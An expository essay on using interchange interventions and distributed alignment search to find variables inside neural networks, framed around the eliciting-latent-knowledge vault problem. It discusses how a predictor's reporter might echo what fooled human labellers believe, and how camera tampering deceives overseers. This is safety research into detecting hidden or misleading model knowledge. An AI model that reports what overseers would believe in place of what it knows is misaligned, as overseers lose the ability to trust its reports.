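A learned rotation is one kind of alignment map. It relies on the assumption that each variable corresponds to the same set of directions for every input, and that different variables lie at right angles to each other. Researchers call this linear encoding. It is a weaker assumption than each variable having its own group of neurons, which *Parasite Features* (2026) describes as typically too strong an assumption for deep networks.

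The assumption can still be false. In Wentworth's switchboard, the screen that shows a given room depends on the position of a switch, so no single rotation can separate the two pictures. If a network stores a variable this way, DAS gets an imperfect score even though the network uses the variable. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) also considers nonlinear alignment maps, which avoid the assumption but have other problems.

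### Information that a network holds but does not use

A more familiar way to look for a variable is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the variable from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the variable, but the network may not use it.

Geiger and colleagues used a tiny adding network in 2021 to show that a probe can find a value the network doesn't use. The network's three hidden units hold x + y, x + y + z, and z, and the output copies the second unit. A probe can read x + y perfectly from the first unit. But if we take the base input (1, 2, 3) and copy in the first unit's value from a run on (4, 5, 6), the output stays at 6 instead of changing to 9 + 3 = 12.

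They found a similar contrast in BERT, an early language model. The task was to decide whether one artificial sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences were full of words like "every", "no" and "not". The high-level model computes how matching phrases in the two sentences relate and combines these relations step by step. BERT got 88% of the test examples right, and an LSTM, an older type of network, got 46%.

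For each intermediate relation, Geiger and colleagues tried swapping internal states between all one million ordered pairs from 1,000 examples. They looked for the largest group of examples in which every swap between members gave the output the high-level model predicted. These groups were much larger for BERT than for the LSTM, but the high-level model did not fit all of BERT's behavior. Probes detected the relation between the sentences' object phrases in nearly every part of BERT they examined, but swaps worked in only a few places, most reliably in the fourth layer above an adjective.

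In the vault example, a probe could therefore detect whether the diamond is there from activations that don't affect the predictor's forecast. An interchange intervention would rule out those activations, at least if it didn't disturb anything else.

### What the first DAS experiments found

Geiger and colleagues first applied DAS to a small network that had learned the hierarchical equality task perfectly. The network represented each object as a list of random numbers, and it also answered correctly for objects it had never seen. They compared three high-level models, all of which give the right answer for every input. These are the best scores in the network's first layer:

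| Intermediate variables | DAS | Search over groups of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| L and R | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| L only | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The scores somewhat favor DAS because they come from the training pairs and the best of three runs, but the gap is still large. The network's first layer contains both equality relations, and a search restricted to neurons would have missed them. In the third layer, the best score for L and R was only 0.53, presumably because the network had already combined them into its answer.

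A perfect score can still mislead readers about what a subspace contains. In a second experiment, a BERT model classified whether one sentence implied another when the two differed by one word, such as "taxi" and "car". Being in a taxi implies being in a car, but adding "not" to both sentences reverses the implication. The high-level model had one variable for whether the first word implies the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. DAS found both in BERT's ninth layer with an IIA of 1.00.

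Geiger and colleagues then trained a second rotation inside the subspace for the relation between the words, and it isolated the identity of one of the words with an IIA of 0.98. The apparent variable for the relation was therefore close to a record of the two words. The original test could not distinguish such a record from a variable for the relation, because copying both words also copies whatever relation holds between them. The same check on the equality network scored 0.51, about chance, which suggests that this network had computed "same or different" and discarded the objects.

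A perfect score for D in the vault might likewise come from a subspace that stores the diamond's coordinates, if a later layer computes whether they are inside the vault. The subspace would still be useful for finding the diamond, but the researcher would be wrong to conclude that the predictor had a variable for "in the vault" at that point in the network.

### Scaling the search to a language model

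DAS requires the researcher to choose k, the number of coordinates. Trying every value is impractical for a large model. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduces Boundless DAS, which learns k along with the rotation.

Boundless DAS places two adjustable boundaries, b₁ and b₂, among the rotated coordinates. Coordinate i receives the weight

sigmoid((i − b₁)/β) × sigmoid((b₂ − i)/β),

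where the sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The weight is close to 1 between the boundaries and close to 0 outside them. During training, a coordinate with a weight of 0.7 takes 70% of its value from the source and 30% from the base. The parameter β gradually shrinks, which makes the boundaries sharper, and in the final test every coordinate comes entirely from one input or the other.

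Wu and colleagues used this method on Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it a price range and an amount, and asked it to say yes only if the amount was in the range. Suppose the base input has an amount of $1.50 and a range of $2 to $6, and the source input has an amount of $8 and a range of $3 to $7. Both answers are no, but $1.50 fails only the lower limit and $8 fails only the upper one. If we copy the result of the lower-limit check from the source to the base, the base should pass both checks, and the answer should change to yes.

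Alpaca answered 85% of the questions correctly. Wu and colleagues tested four high-level models:

| Intermediate variables | Best IIA |
|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 0.90 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 |
| The range as a single unit | 0.72 |

Random rotations scored roughly 0.50 for the two models with limit checks and 0.60 for the others. The two models with limit checks therefore describe Alpaca's computation much better than the other two, although all four solve the task. IIA can exceed task accuracy because a swap sometimes moves the network into a state from which it answers correctly. On questions that Alpaca got wrong, the model with two checks still reached an IIA of 0.71, so Alpaca may have used the same method there and narrowly missed the answer.

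The rotation also worked in conditions it hadn't been trained on. Wu and colleagues trained one on the range from $5.49 to $8.49 and tested it on $2.51 to $5.51, where its IIA was 0.95. For the causal model with two checks, IIA was 0.83 both when they put irrelevant text before the question and when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No".

These transfer tests matter because DAS can exploit accidental structure in a network. Geiger and colleagues had tested DAS on untrained networks for the equality task. Its score stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. Wu and colleagues ran a similar check on an untrained language model the size of Alpaca. Some rotations reached an IIA of 69%, barely above the 66% from always giving the most common answer, and the score fell to 0% in every transfer test.

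A failed search is harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues note that a network might encode the variable nonlinearly or use an algorithm nobody thought to test.

### How well current methods locate variables

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing DAS with other interpretability methods on the same models and data. They first removed every example that the language model answered incorrectly. One task uses multiple-choice questions, and its high-level model finds the position of the right answer, then looks up the letter beside it.

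Suppose the base question has the choices A to D and the right answer is D. The source question uses other letters, and its right answer is second in the list, labeled Q. Copying the position of the right answer from the source question should make the network answer B, the second letter in the base question, while copying the letter should make it answer Q. A method therefore gets credit for finding the position only if it can copy the position without also copying the letter.

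Another task asks about the country, continent or language of a city. If the base question asks for the country of Paris and the source mentions Tokyo, copying the country should change the answer to Japan, but copying the continent should leave it as France. Half of the base questions ask about the attribute that the researcher copies, so a method has to change some answers and preserve others.

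The following scores are for Llama-3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters. Each cell gives the average IIA over all layers as a percentage, with the best layer in brackets.

| Variable | All activations | Selected neurons | Selected autoencoder features | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, simple questions | 46 (68) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 77 (91) |
| Answer letter, simple questions | 77 (100) | 86 (100) | 80 (99) | 94 (100) |
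| Answer position, school science questions | 47 (72) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 74 (84) |
| Continent of a city | 53 (62) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 75 (83) |
| Country of a city | 47 (53) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 58 (64) |
| Language of a city | 47 (57) | 58 (64) | 55 (57) | 63 (70) |

DAS has the highest average in every row. Mueller and colleagues find this unsurprising, since only DAS uses the high-level model to construct its features. The other methods start from ready-made features and use the high-level model only to select among them.

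The result for sparse autoencoders is more informative because they produce features without a hypothesis about what the network computes. That would make them convenient for finding a concept nobody had specified in advance, but their features were no better than ordinary neurons, and in this table they were worse.

The scores also depend heavily on the variable. Copying all the activations works perfectly for the answer letter in some layers, perhaps because little else there affects the output, but it fails when several variables share the same activations. Even DAS separates a city's country from its other attributes in only 64% of tests in its best layer. DAS did worse on the carry in two-digit addition, averaging 54% on Llama-3.1. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports at most 12.5% for Boundless DAS on a carry in four-digit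 problems.

Newer versions of DAS have raised some of these numbers. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the same benchmark. The winning entries added nonlinear steps and raised the average for continents from 75 to 84 and for countries from 58 to 70. Arad and colleagues warn that such a flexible method might learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the network.

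Better controls can reduce that risk. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026), a study of grammar in language models, pairs every DAS intervention with a control trained on the same sentences with flipped labels. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) avoids training on swaps. It describes a network's activations as combinations of items and their positions, then uses this description to replace one item with another. These edits almost always worked in small networks that manipulate sequences of letters. The description was not optimised to make the edits work, so their success is stronger evidence that it matches the network's encoding.

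### Automating the search

Ordinary DAS examines one place at a time. A language model has a separate list of activations for every token (a word or piece of a word) in every layer, so a researcher may have to train hundreds of rotations to find one variable.

*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a second neural network for part of this search. This network receives a description in words, such as "the country of a city", and the target model's activations on the base and the source. It selects which tokens to swap and which subspace to use. For the base "Vienna is in" and the source "I love Paris", it selects the last token of "Vienna" and the token "Paris", and the swap makes the target model continue with "France".

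HyperDAS had the best results at the time on the full set of tests behind the benchmark's city questions, using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. It still needs a researcher to choose the layer, and it learns from examples with known answers. Sun and colleagues worry that such a powerful search tool could insert information into the target model, so they restricted its design to make this less likely.

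PLOT compares the effects of swaps before it learns any rotation. It records how swapping each high-level variable changes the high-level model's output across many pairs of inputs, and how swapping the state at each candidate place changes the network's output. It then matches the two sets of records using optimal transport, a method for pairing up two collections so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible. For example, a place is a good candidate for L if swapping its state changes the output in the same way as swapping L.

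Chang and colleagues tested PLOT on multiple-choice questions with Gemma-2, a model with 2 billion parameters. PLOT's matches alone came within 3.5 percentage points of the accuracy of a full DAS search. When they used PLOT to choose the places and DAS to learn the subspaces, accuracy was similar to that of full DAS, and the search was about 20 times faster. In a small network that adds binary numbers, the search was 3.6 times faster.

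These methods speed up the search, but a person still has to supply the high-level model and the correct output for each swap. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) reduces the work of supplying correct outputs. The researcher lists the answers a variable can produce and states which one an intervention should select, and the method gets the expected answer from the network itself.

*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that an existing algorithm can recover a causal abstraction from the low-level system alone, without being given a high-level model. The proof assumes that many low-level variables have similar roles, so that a few hidden factors can summarize their effects. These factors have no human names, so someone looking for the diamond would still have to work out which of them, if any, played the diamond's causal role.

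## Stating the diamond's causal role as a testable hypothesis

Researchers must write down the diamond's causal role before they can search for it. Scientists do something similar when they introduce a word for something they know only through its causes and effects, such as a hormone whose chemical formula is still unknown. Philosophers of science have a method for defining such words.

### Defining a word by a causal role

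The method goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, and David Lewis turned it into a full account of definition. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, gives the example of a detective who tells a roomful of people that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body. The detective says that X was once Body's business partner, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room. The listeners have never heard these names used this way, but they can work out that "X" means whoever fits what the detective says about X. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, then X must be Plum.

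Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, gives the general procedure:

1. Write the theory as one long sentence, Theory(t₁, …, tₙ), where t₁ to tₙ are the new terms. People must already understand all the other words.
2. Replace the new terms with variables, which gives Theory(x₁, …, xₙ).
3. State that something fits: there are x₁, …, xₙ such that Theory(x₁, …, xₙ). Philosophers call this the Ramsey sentence. It has the same consequences as the original theory for everything that the old words could already describe.
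4. Let t₁ to tₙ name the things that fit, provided that exactly one set of things does.

If nothing fits, the terms name nothing. One example is "phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought burning materials gave off. Lewis holds that the terms also name nothing if two sets of things fit equally well, because there is then no single set to name. An imperfect fit can be enough. If the detective says that Y went to the attic at 11:17 when it was really 11:37, the names still refer to the people who fit the story best, as long as they fit well enough and nobody else fits equally well.

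The procedure defines all the new terms together. Part of X's role is to have given Z the pipe, so nobody can fully check whether Plum is X without also asking who Z is. The definition of the diamond depends on the definition of camera tampering in the same way.

Such a theory specifies what Lewis calls a causal role. Schwarz, in *Causation and the Ramsey-Carnap-Lewis account of theoretical terms*, considers it a mistake to equate theoretical roles with causal ones. For example, a full theory of diamonds might also include the fact that they consist of carbon. The vault model includes only causes and effects, the part of the theory that interventions can test.

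### The vault model as a theory

A high-level causal model is a theory of this kind. For the predictor, the Ramsey sentence of the vault model would be roughly this:

*There are variables x_S, x_T, x_D and x_P inside the predictor such that x_D = 1 − x_S, x_P = max(x_D, x_T), and the forecast video shows a diamond exactly when x_P is 1. If someone sets one of these variables from outside, the other equations still hold.*

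The sentence leaves out the viewer's belief, B, because a predictor can forecast a video without computing what a viewer will believe about it. Everything the sentence does include is either arithmetic or something a researcher can observe or do.

The sentence also needs a link to the world outside the network, which people provide by labeling the runs. The value of x_S should be 1 in runs where a thief takes the diamond, and x_T should be 1 in runs where someone tampers with the camera. Without this link, the diamond and the tampering would be hard to tell apart, because they have the same kind of effect on P = max(D, T). They differ in their causes, since a theft removes the diamond but not the tampering.

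One of Lewis's own examples closely resembles an alignment search. At first, people know a machine only through laws such as "in state 3, this input produces that output and sends the machine into state 5". Later they obtain a complete account of its mechanism. If certain physical states obey the laws and no others do, then those are the states that the laws were about. For a neural network, the complete account already exists, since researchers can read every weight and activation. The search looks for activations that obey the high-level model's equations, and a successful search supports a short argument:

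- The diamond variable is whatever occupies the diamond's causal role, by definition.
- This subspace occupies that role, according to the intervention experiments.
- Therefore, this subspace is the diamond variable.

Lewis used an argument of this form to identify mental states with brain states. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) apply the same idea to neural networks in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They assume that the inputs and outputs already have meaning and ask how the parts of the network between them acquire it. In their account, part of a network represents a property if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information for its task, and the part can misrepresent the property.

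A probe tests only whether a model contains the information, which doesn't show that the model acts on it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), language models acted as agents in a simple grid world, and information relevant to the task could remain available inside them even when they acted poorly. Editing an internal representation that predicted how decisively an agent would act affected its choices much less than editing its written reasoning did.

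Suppose the predictor's supposed diamond variable is 1 in a few runs where the diamond has gone, and the forecast is wrong as a result. A high-level model in which the variable means "the diamond is present, or this is one of those few runs" would match the network exactly. Geiger and colleagues point out that we can call the predictor mistaken about the diamond only if we prefer the simpler model, in which the variable means "the diamond is present", even though it fits less well. They suggest that simpler models may be better at predicting what a system will do.

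### What each intervention does to the video

The table shows what the vault model predicts when we change one variable from its current value to the other and recompute everything downstream.

| Situation | No change | Change D | Change P | Change B | Change T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has happened | diamond | empty | empty | diamond | diamond |
| Tampering, diamond still there | diamond | diamond | empty | diamond | diamond |
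| Open theft | empty | diamond | diamond | empty | diamond |
| Theft behind a doctored picture | diamond | diamond | empty | diamond | empty |

Changing B never changes the video, as in the earlier example of the friend's phone call. This rules out B as a candidate for the diamond even in the easy cases, where D and B always have the same value.

Ruling out B still leaves P, which always equals B in this model. A reporter that reads P therefore gives the same answers as the human simulator. It would report that the diamond is safe whenever a viewer would believe so, even when the viewer is fooled.

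P is much harder to rule out. When nobody has tampered with the camera, D and P have the same value, and changing either one alone has the same effect on the video. No number of untampered runs can separate them if we change only one variable at a time. If we had already found both, we could change one while holding the other fixed. Setting D to 0 with P held at 1 would leave the diamond in the video, while setting P to 0 with D held at 1 would remove it. But a researcher with only one candidate cannot do this. Single changes tell D and P apart only in the two situations with tampering, where setting P to 0 empties the pedestal in the video and changing D has no effect.

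The test could be an interchange intervention. The base would be a tampered run with the diamond still in place, and the source would be an open theft, where D and P are both 0. If we copy D into the base, the forecast should still show a diamond, because the doctored picture hides the change. If we copy P, the forecast should show an empty pedestal. A candidate that makes the forecast show an empty pedestal when copied is therefore the appearance variable.

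If a swap has no effect, the candidate might be D or a set of activations that the network never uses. To rule out the second possibility, swapping the candidate must also change the video when there is no tampering. Even then, we cannot tell from these swaps whether the candidate holds the right value when a doctored picture hides a theft, which is the case the owner cares about most. Changing D alone has no visible effect in that case.

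We can reveal the value of D by also setting T to 0, which removes the tampering from the predictor's computation. The equation for P becomes P = max(D, 0) = D, so the forecast shows whether the diamond is really there. Tampered runs with and without a theft originally produced the same forecast, but now the forecast shows an empty pedestal if there was a theft and the diamond if there wasn't.

This also gives a better test of a candidate. In a tampered theft, we set T to 0 and hold the candidate at its original value. If the candidate is D, that value is 0, so the forecast should show an empty pedestal. If it is P, the value is 1, so the forecast should still show a diamond.

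Removing the tampering can mislead us if the theft depended on it. In the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues imagine a competent robber who first makes the camera show a safe diamond, and then steals the real one only if nobody will notice. S then depends on T, so setting T to 0 also prevents the theft, and the recomputed video shows a diamond even though the robber took it in the original run. To get the right answer, we would have to hold S or D at its original value while removing the tampering, which requires finding one of them first.

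The same robber also weakens the argument against B. The robber acts on what the owner will believe, so a variable for the owner's future belief could affect whether the diamond is stolen, and therefore the video. The model would then need separate variables for different times, such as "what the owner will believe tonight, as the robber expects it this morning" and "what the owner believes tonight".

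### Finding the tampering and labelling it

To run these tests, the researcher must find T inside the predictor, which requires examples in which people know that someone tampered with the camera. Finding D also requires these examples, because the high-level model must predict the output of every interchange intervention, and it can predict correctly only if the labels for S and T are correct in both runs.

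Suppose the base is an open theft and the source is a theft hidden by a doctored picture. Suppose also that the person labeling the source sees a diamond and records that nothing happened. The high-level model then has D = 1 for the source and predicts that copying that value into the base will make a diamond appear.

| What we copy | True value in the source | Resulting video | Prediction from the wrong label | Score |
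|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | empty | diamond | miss |
| P | 1 | diamond | diamond | match |

The test therefore rejects D, the correct variable, and accepts P, the appearance variable. The same happens if the mislabelled run is the base and an open theft is the source. According to the labels, copying D should empty the pedestal in the picture, but the undetected tampering keeps the diamond there, whereas copying P removes it.

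If the labellers never recognise tampering, P gets a perfect score and D does not. A search that learns a subspace from these labels, such as distributed alignment search, will then favour P. This is the reporter problem again, because training favours whatever reproduces the labellers' mistakes. Intervening inside the network does not avoid the problem, since human judgement still determines which result counts as correct. If the labellers miss only some of the tampering, the outcome depends partly on how often the missed cases occur.

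The labels would be correct for the clumsy tampering in the easy training cases and for tampering that people stage themselves. Staged runs are more useful here because they can include a theft hidden by a convincing picture. A researcher could use staged runs to find subspaces for both D and T, then check the combined interventions on other staged runs held out from the search.

The remaining difficulty is that T is a single variable in the vault model but could correspond to many variables in the predictor. Christiano and colleagues list several ways footage can look normal without showing what is actually in the vault. The data may not come from the camera at all, the camera's light detectors may fail, or the camera may work but point at a screen showing a moving picture. A predictor might represent each of these separately. If a researcher has found only the variable for false data, setting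 it to 0 does not rule out a screen in front of the lens.

Christiano and colleagues require only that the reporter distinguish the expected history, in which the diamond looks safe because it has stayed where it was, from any other history that produces the same footage. The reporter would not have to explain how the deception works. But an intervention that restores the expected history has to remove every kind of interference in the run.

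### A scale under the pedestal

Another way to separate D from P is to give the diamond more effects. Suppose the owner puts a scale under the pedestal, and the predictor learns to forecast its reading as well as the video. We add a variable U for tampering with the scale and a variable W for the reading, with the equation

W = max(D, U).

W is 1 if the scale registers the diamond's weight. Now changing D alone and changing P alone have different effects even when nobody has tampered with anything:

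| Change to an ordinary run | Video | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Set D to 0 | empty | no weight |
| Set P to 0 | empty | weight |

The scale also helps when the diamond has been stolen and the camera picture doctored. As long as U is 0, setting D to 1 changes the scale's reading from "no weight" to "weight", so D still has a visible effect.

In Lewis's terms, the scale makes the theory stronger, which makes it less likely that several things will fit the theory but more likely that nothing will. If the predictor forecasts weight and appearance by separate methods that share no variable for the diamond, nothing inside the predictor fits the new theory.

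The original difficulty recurs in a new form if a candidate subspace contains both the diamond's appearance on video and its apparent weight. In untampered runs, copying this pair has the same effects as copying D. Runs in which someone has tampered with only one sensor can distinguish the pair from D. For example, if only the camera is compromised, setting D to 0 changes the scale's reading but leaves the diamond in the video, whereas setting both parts of the pair to 0 changes the video too.

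When someone has tampered with both sensors, changing D affects neither. The researcher again has to remove the tampering to see what D is, which now means locating U as well as T. Each extra sensor makes D's role more specific and deception harder, but it also adds another kind of tampering to recognise and find in the network.

### Truth and belief in language models

Researchers have run similar tests on language models, using stories in which a character's beliefs can differ from the truth. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses short stories about two characters who each fill an opaque container. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model must answer what one character believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that character has no way of knowing. Some stories also state whether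 each character can see what the other does.

The experiments used two Llama models, with 70 and 405 billion parameters, and a Qwen model with 14 billion. The models answered 88% to 97% of the questions correctly, depending on the model and on whether the story mentioned who could see whom. Each intervention experiment used 80 pairs of stories, and the model had answered the questions about all of them correctly before the swap.

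The high-level model that Prakash and colleagues proposed marks each character, container and drink as first or second of its kind. To answer a question, it finds the position of the drink that goes with the character and container, then looks up which drink is at that position. Suppose the base story has beer first and coffee second, and the correct answer is coffee. In the source story, the correct answer is tea, which comes first. If the activations hold only a position, copying them should make the model answer "beer", the first drink in the base story, although it isn't the correct answer in either story.

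Prakash and colleagues saw this in the 70-billion-parameter model when they copied the activations at the last token in layers 34 to 52. After layer 56, copying them produced "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the model had replaced the position with the drink itself.

The visibility experiment is closer to the vault. Whether Bob can see Carla doesn't change what is in her cup, but it determines whether the contents affect his belief. Tampering likewise determines whether the viewer can see that the diamond is gone. In the base story, one character could not see the other, and the correct answer was "unknown". Prakash and colleagues replaced the activations for the visibility sentence with those from a story in which the character could see. Between layers 10 and 23, this changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the actual drink. In layers 24 to 31, they also had to copy the activations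 for the question that followed, and in later layers copying only the question's activations was enough.

The vault's owner has a false belief, unlike the characters in these stories, who are only ignorant. Prakash and colleagues repeated some of the experiments on BigToM, an existing set of stories that includes false beliefs. Swapping the visibility information between a story with a true belief and one with a false belief changed the answer as expected, in a similar range of layers. They call this evidence preliminary because the BigToM stories are too irregular for many of the swaps.

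*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot in language models* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) compares belief and truth more directly. Its texts state both, for instance that Anna believes a cup is blue and that it is really red. The model then completes either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". The study uses distributed alignment search on Qwen, Mistral and OLMo models with 7 or 14 billion parameters.

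A subspace trained to control the answer about Anna's belief also controlled the answer about reality, with 87% to 95% of its usual effect. The same subspace seems to hold either colour, without recording whether it is believed or real. A different part of the network, at the end of the question, selects which of the two to report. Copying that part from a question about reality switched the model's answer from the believed colour to the true one in every test, and never carried over the colour from the source text.

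A researcher who looked only at the subspace for colours would have found no difference between belief and truth. A probe could perfectly distinguish believed colours from real ones using the activations at the colour word, but that information wasn't in the subspace that controlled the answer. In a predictor, D and B might similarly share a subspace, with another variable determining which of them it holds or which one the network reads. A high-level model that gives D and B separate variables would then need revising before a search could succeed.

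Both experiments show that, when researchers know the truth, interventions can separate it from what someone believes. The researchers knew the truth because they wrote the stories. They also specified in the text who can see what, which corresponds to labelling every case of tampering. The vault's owner has no such labels for the runs that matter most.

A language model learns from text that discusses both facts and beliefs, so a researcher can ask it about either and check the answer. The predictor, by contrast, outputs only a prediction of what the camera will show. Setting T to 0 is the nearest equivalent of adding "in fact" to the question, and it works only if the researcher has found the right T for that run.

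A result from the BigToM check suggests this could fail. The model seemed to solve both sets of stories in the same way and in similar layers, but Prakash and colleagues found that the subspaces holding the same kind of information differed significantly between the two sets. If a predictor likewise stored staged tampering and a real thief's tampering in different subspaces, setting the staged kind to 0 would leave the thief's picture in place, and the forecast would still show a diamond.

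## The network's computation and the world it models

The arrows in the vault model show the order of causes in the world, but an interchange intervention tests the order in which a network computes its activations, which may be different. Setting D to 0 in the world means taking the diamond off its pedestal, while in the predictor it means overwriting some activations partway through a calculation. The tests for the diamond's causal role rely on both changes having the same consequences, and whether they do depends on how the predictor computes its forecast.

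### Running a model forward and reasoning backwards

In *ELK Thought Dump*, Demski (2022) calls this assumption "counterfactual correspondence". Two systems correspond in this sense if equivalent changes to them have matching consequences. For example, a computer model of a hurricane might store the air pressure at each location. If we change one of these numbers, the rest of the simulation should respond much as the real hurricane would to the same change in pressure.

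Demski long thought this was the right account of how beliefs correspond to reality. If all models worked this way, we could find where a predictor represents a hurricane by looking for computations that match the human model of a hurricane. Humans may be wrong about what causes what, so Demski suggests averaging the mismatch over several causal models, weighting each model by how probable humans consider it.

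The objection, which Demski also raises, is that a system can use a causal model without running it in causal order. Suppose a program simulates the vault forward by drawing a value for S, computing D from S, and then computing the picture. If we overwrite D partway through, the picture changes but S does not, as would happen in the world.

Christiano and colleagues note that sampling forward from a Bayes net is easy, but conditioning on an observation can be very hard, because it means finding the best explanation for that observation. A predictor usually has to condition, because it has seen part of the video and must infer the rest of the situation from it.

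One common method for this is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws many samples instead of calculating the probabilities directly. In a simple version, the program holds the observed variables fixed and fills in the others with guesses. It then redraws the unobserved variables one at a time, each based on the current values of its causes and effects. Over many rounds, the share with S = 1 approaches the probability of a theft given the observations.

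Suppose that thefts happen in one case out of ten and always remove the diamond. In one theft-free case out of twenty, the owner has taken the diamond out for cleaning. If D is 1 when the program redraws S, the program always draws "no theft". If we overwrite D with 0 just before, it draws a theft with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 0.69. In the world, lifting the diamond off its pedestal leaves the probability of an earlier theft at 0.1. But in the program, editing D affects S, which represents a cause of D. The program will also soon redraw D, which may erase the edit.

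Demski calls these reversals "causality inversions". They occur whenever a system draws conclusions about the past from new evidence, not only in MCMC.

### A theft inferred from a torn screen

Christiano and colleagues mention a robber who hides a theft behind a fake screen that later rips. If the camera films the pedestal through the hole, the predictor has to use this footage to forecast what the camera will show after someone takes the screen down.

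Let C be 1 if the hole shows an empty pedestal, and let V now stand for the later video. In the world, the theft determines whether the diamond is there, and the diamond determines both C and V:

S → D → C, and D → V.

The predictor starts from the footage. It could read C, conclude that there was a theft, conclude that the diamond is gone, and forecast an empty pedestal:

C → S → D → V.

The two orders give the same values in every undisturbed run, but different values when someone intervenes. The table starts from a run with a theft, where the hole shows an empty pedestal.

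| Change | In the world | In the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Set S to 0 | The hole shows the diamond, and so does the later video | The recorded clue stays the same, but the forecast shows the diamond |
| Set C to 0 | The theft still happened, and the later video shows an empty pedestal | The predictor computes that there was no theft, and the forecast shows the diamond |

In the world, setting C to 0 could mean taping a photograph of the diamond over the hole, which doesn't bring the diamond back. But copying C into the predictor from a run without a theft changes its forecast. The world's causal model would therefore fail an interchange intervention test as a description of this predictor, even though the predictor's forecasts are perfect. A high-level model that follows the predictor's order of computation would pass. But the theft is an effect of the clue in that model, so a researcher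 who defined the theft by its role in the world would not be looking for it there.

Some tests still work. Copying D, for example, has the expected effect on the forecast because D comes before V in both orders. The test that removes camera tampering is less reliable. Suppose the thief takes the diamond and then doctors the camera, which makes the picture flicker. The predictor might infer the tampering from the flicker and the theft from the tampering. If someone had stopped the thief from reaching the camera, the video would show an empty pedestal. But setting T to 0 inside the predictor removes the value it uses to compute the theft, so the forecast shows a diamond, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the diamond was safe.

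A change in the world can also leave a prediction unchanged. In one of Demski's examples, a predictor sees someone push the first domino in a row and correctly forecasts that the last one will fall. If someone secretly holds the last domino upright, the forecast stays the same, because it depends on the push. Demski concludes that to judge whether a predictor knows something, we should care more about how reliably its belief correlates with the fact than about how the belief would respond if we intervened on the fact.

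Language models compute probable causes from their effects. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models long sequences of letters generated by hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits a letter at each step, so the states cause the letters. Predicting the next letter as well as possible requires the probability of each hidden state given the letters so far.

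Linear probes recovered these probabilities from the models' activations, explaining 83% to 99% of their variation at the best layer. When Balcells and colleagues replaced the part of the activations that encoded the probabilities with values for unrelated ones, the models' predictions became much worse. Patching in appropriate values kept the predictions roughly as good as before. The models therefore seem to use these probabilities. Editing one can change the next prediction, but not the letters in the prompt from which the model computed that probability.

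### What happens when researchers edit a represented world

The best-known experiments use the board game Othello. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, probes could recover the whole board from the network's activations. When the researchers edited this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. Nanda and colleagues got the same result with simple linear edits after they described each square as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white.

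*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) reports that editing the network's representation of the board in one layer works less well than editing it in several, because the activations for earlier moves still carry information about the original game into later layers. But the representation can be quite general. In *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026), a network learned several versions of Othello, and probes trained on one version could be used to edit the board in another.

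Othello is a favourable case because the network's computation can have the same causal order as the game. The moves produce the board, the board determines which moves are legal, and the network receives the moves in the order they were played, so the network doesn't have to infer a cause from its effects.

Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, tested how far the result depends on the world. They trained networks of the same design on different worlds and edited each network's activations in two main ways. A probe edit makes the smallest change to the activations that makes a linear probe read out the new state. An inverse map is a small network that learns to produce activations from a description of the world's state, and its output replaces the activations in one layer. Neither method trains on the outputs the edits should produce, so a successful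 edit is less likely to be an artefact of the search.

The Edit Index scores the part of the prediction that should change. It is +1 if that part matches the edited world and −1 if it matches the unedited one. The second column shows how well a linear probe reads the state, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than a guess that ignores the network.

| World | Probe accuracy | Edit Index, probe edit | Edit Index, inverse map |
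|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, standard rules | 0.98 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
| Othello, simpler placement rule | 0.95 | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Othello, simpler placement rule, pieces never flip | 0.99 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Othello, standard placement rule, pieces never flip | 1.00 | −0.95 | −0.93 |
| Two moving discs | 0.87 | −0.10 | +0.59 |

Under the standard rules, the edits worked about as well for boards that no legal game could produce as for legal ones. Such boards cannot have appeared in training, so the network's response to them is good evidence that its computation includes the board as a variable with its own effects.

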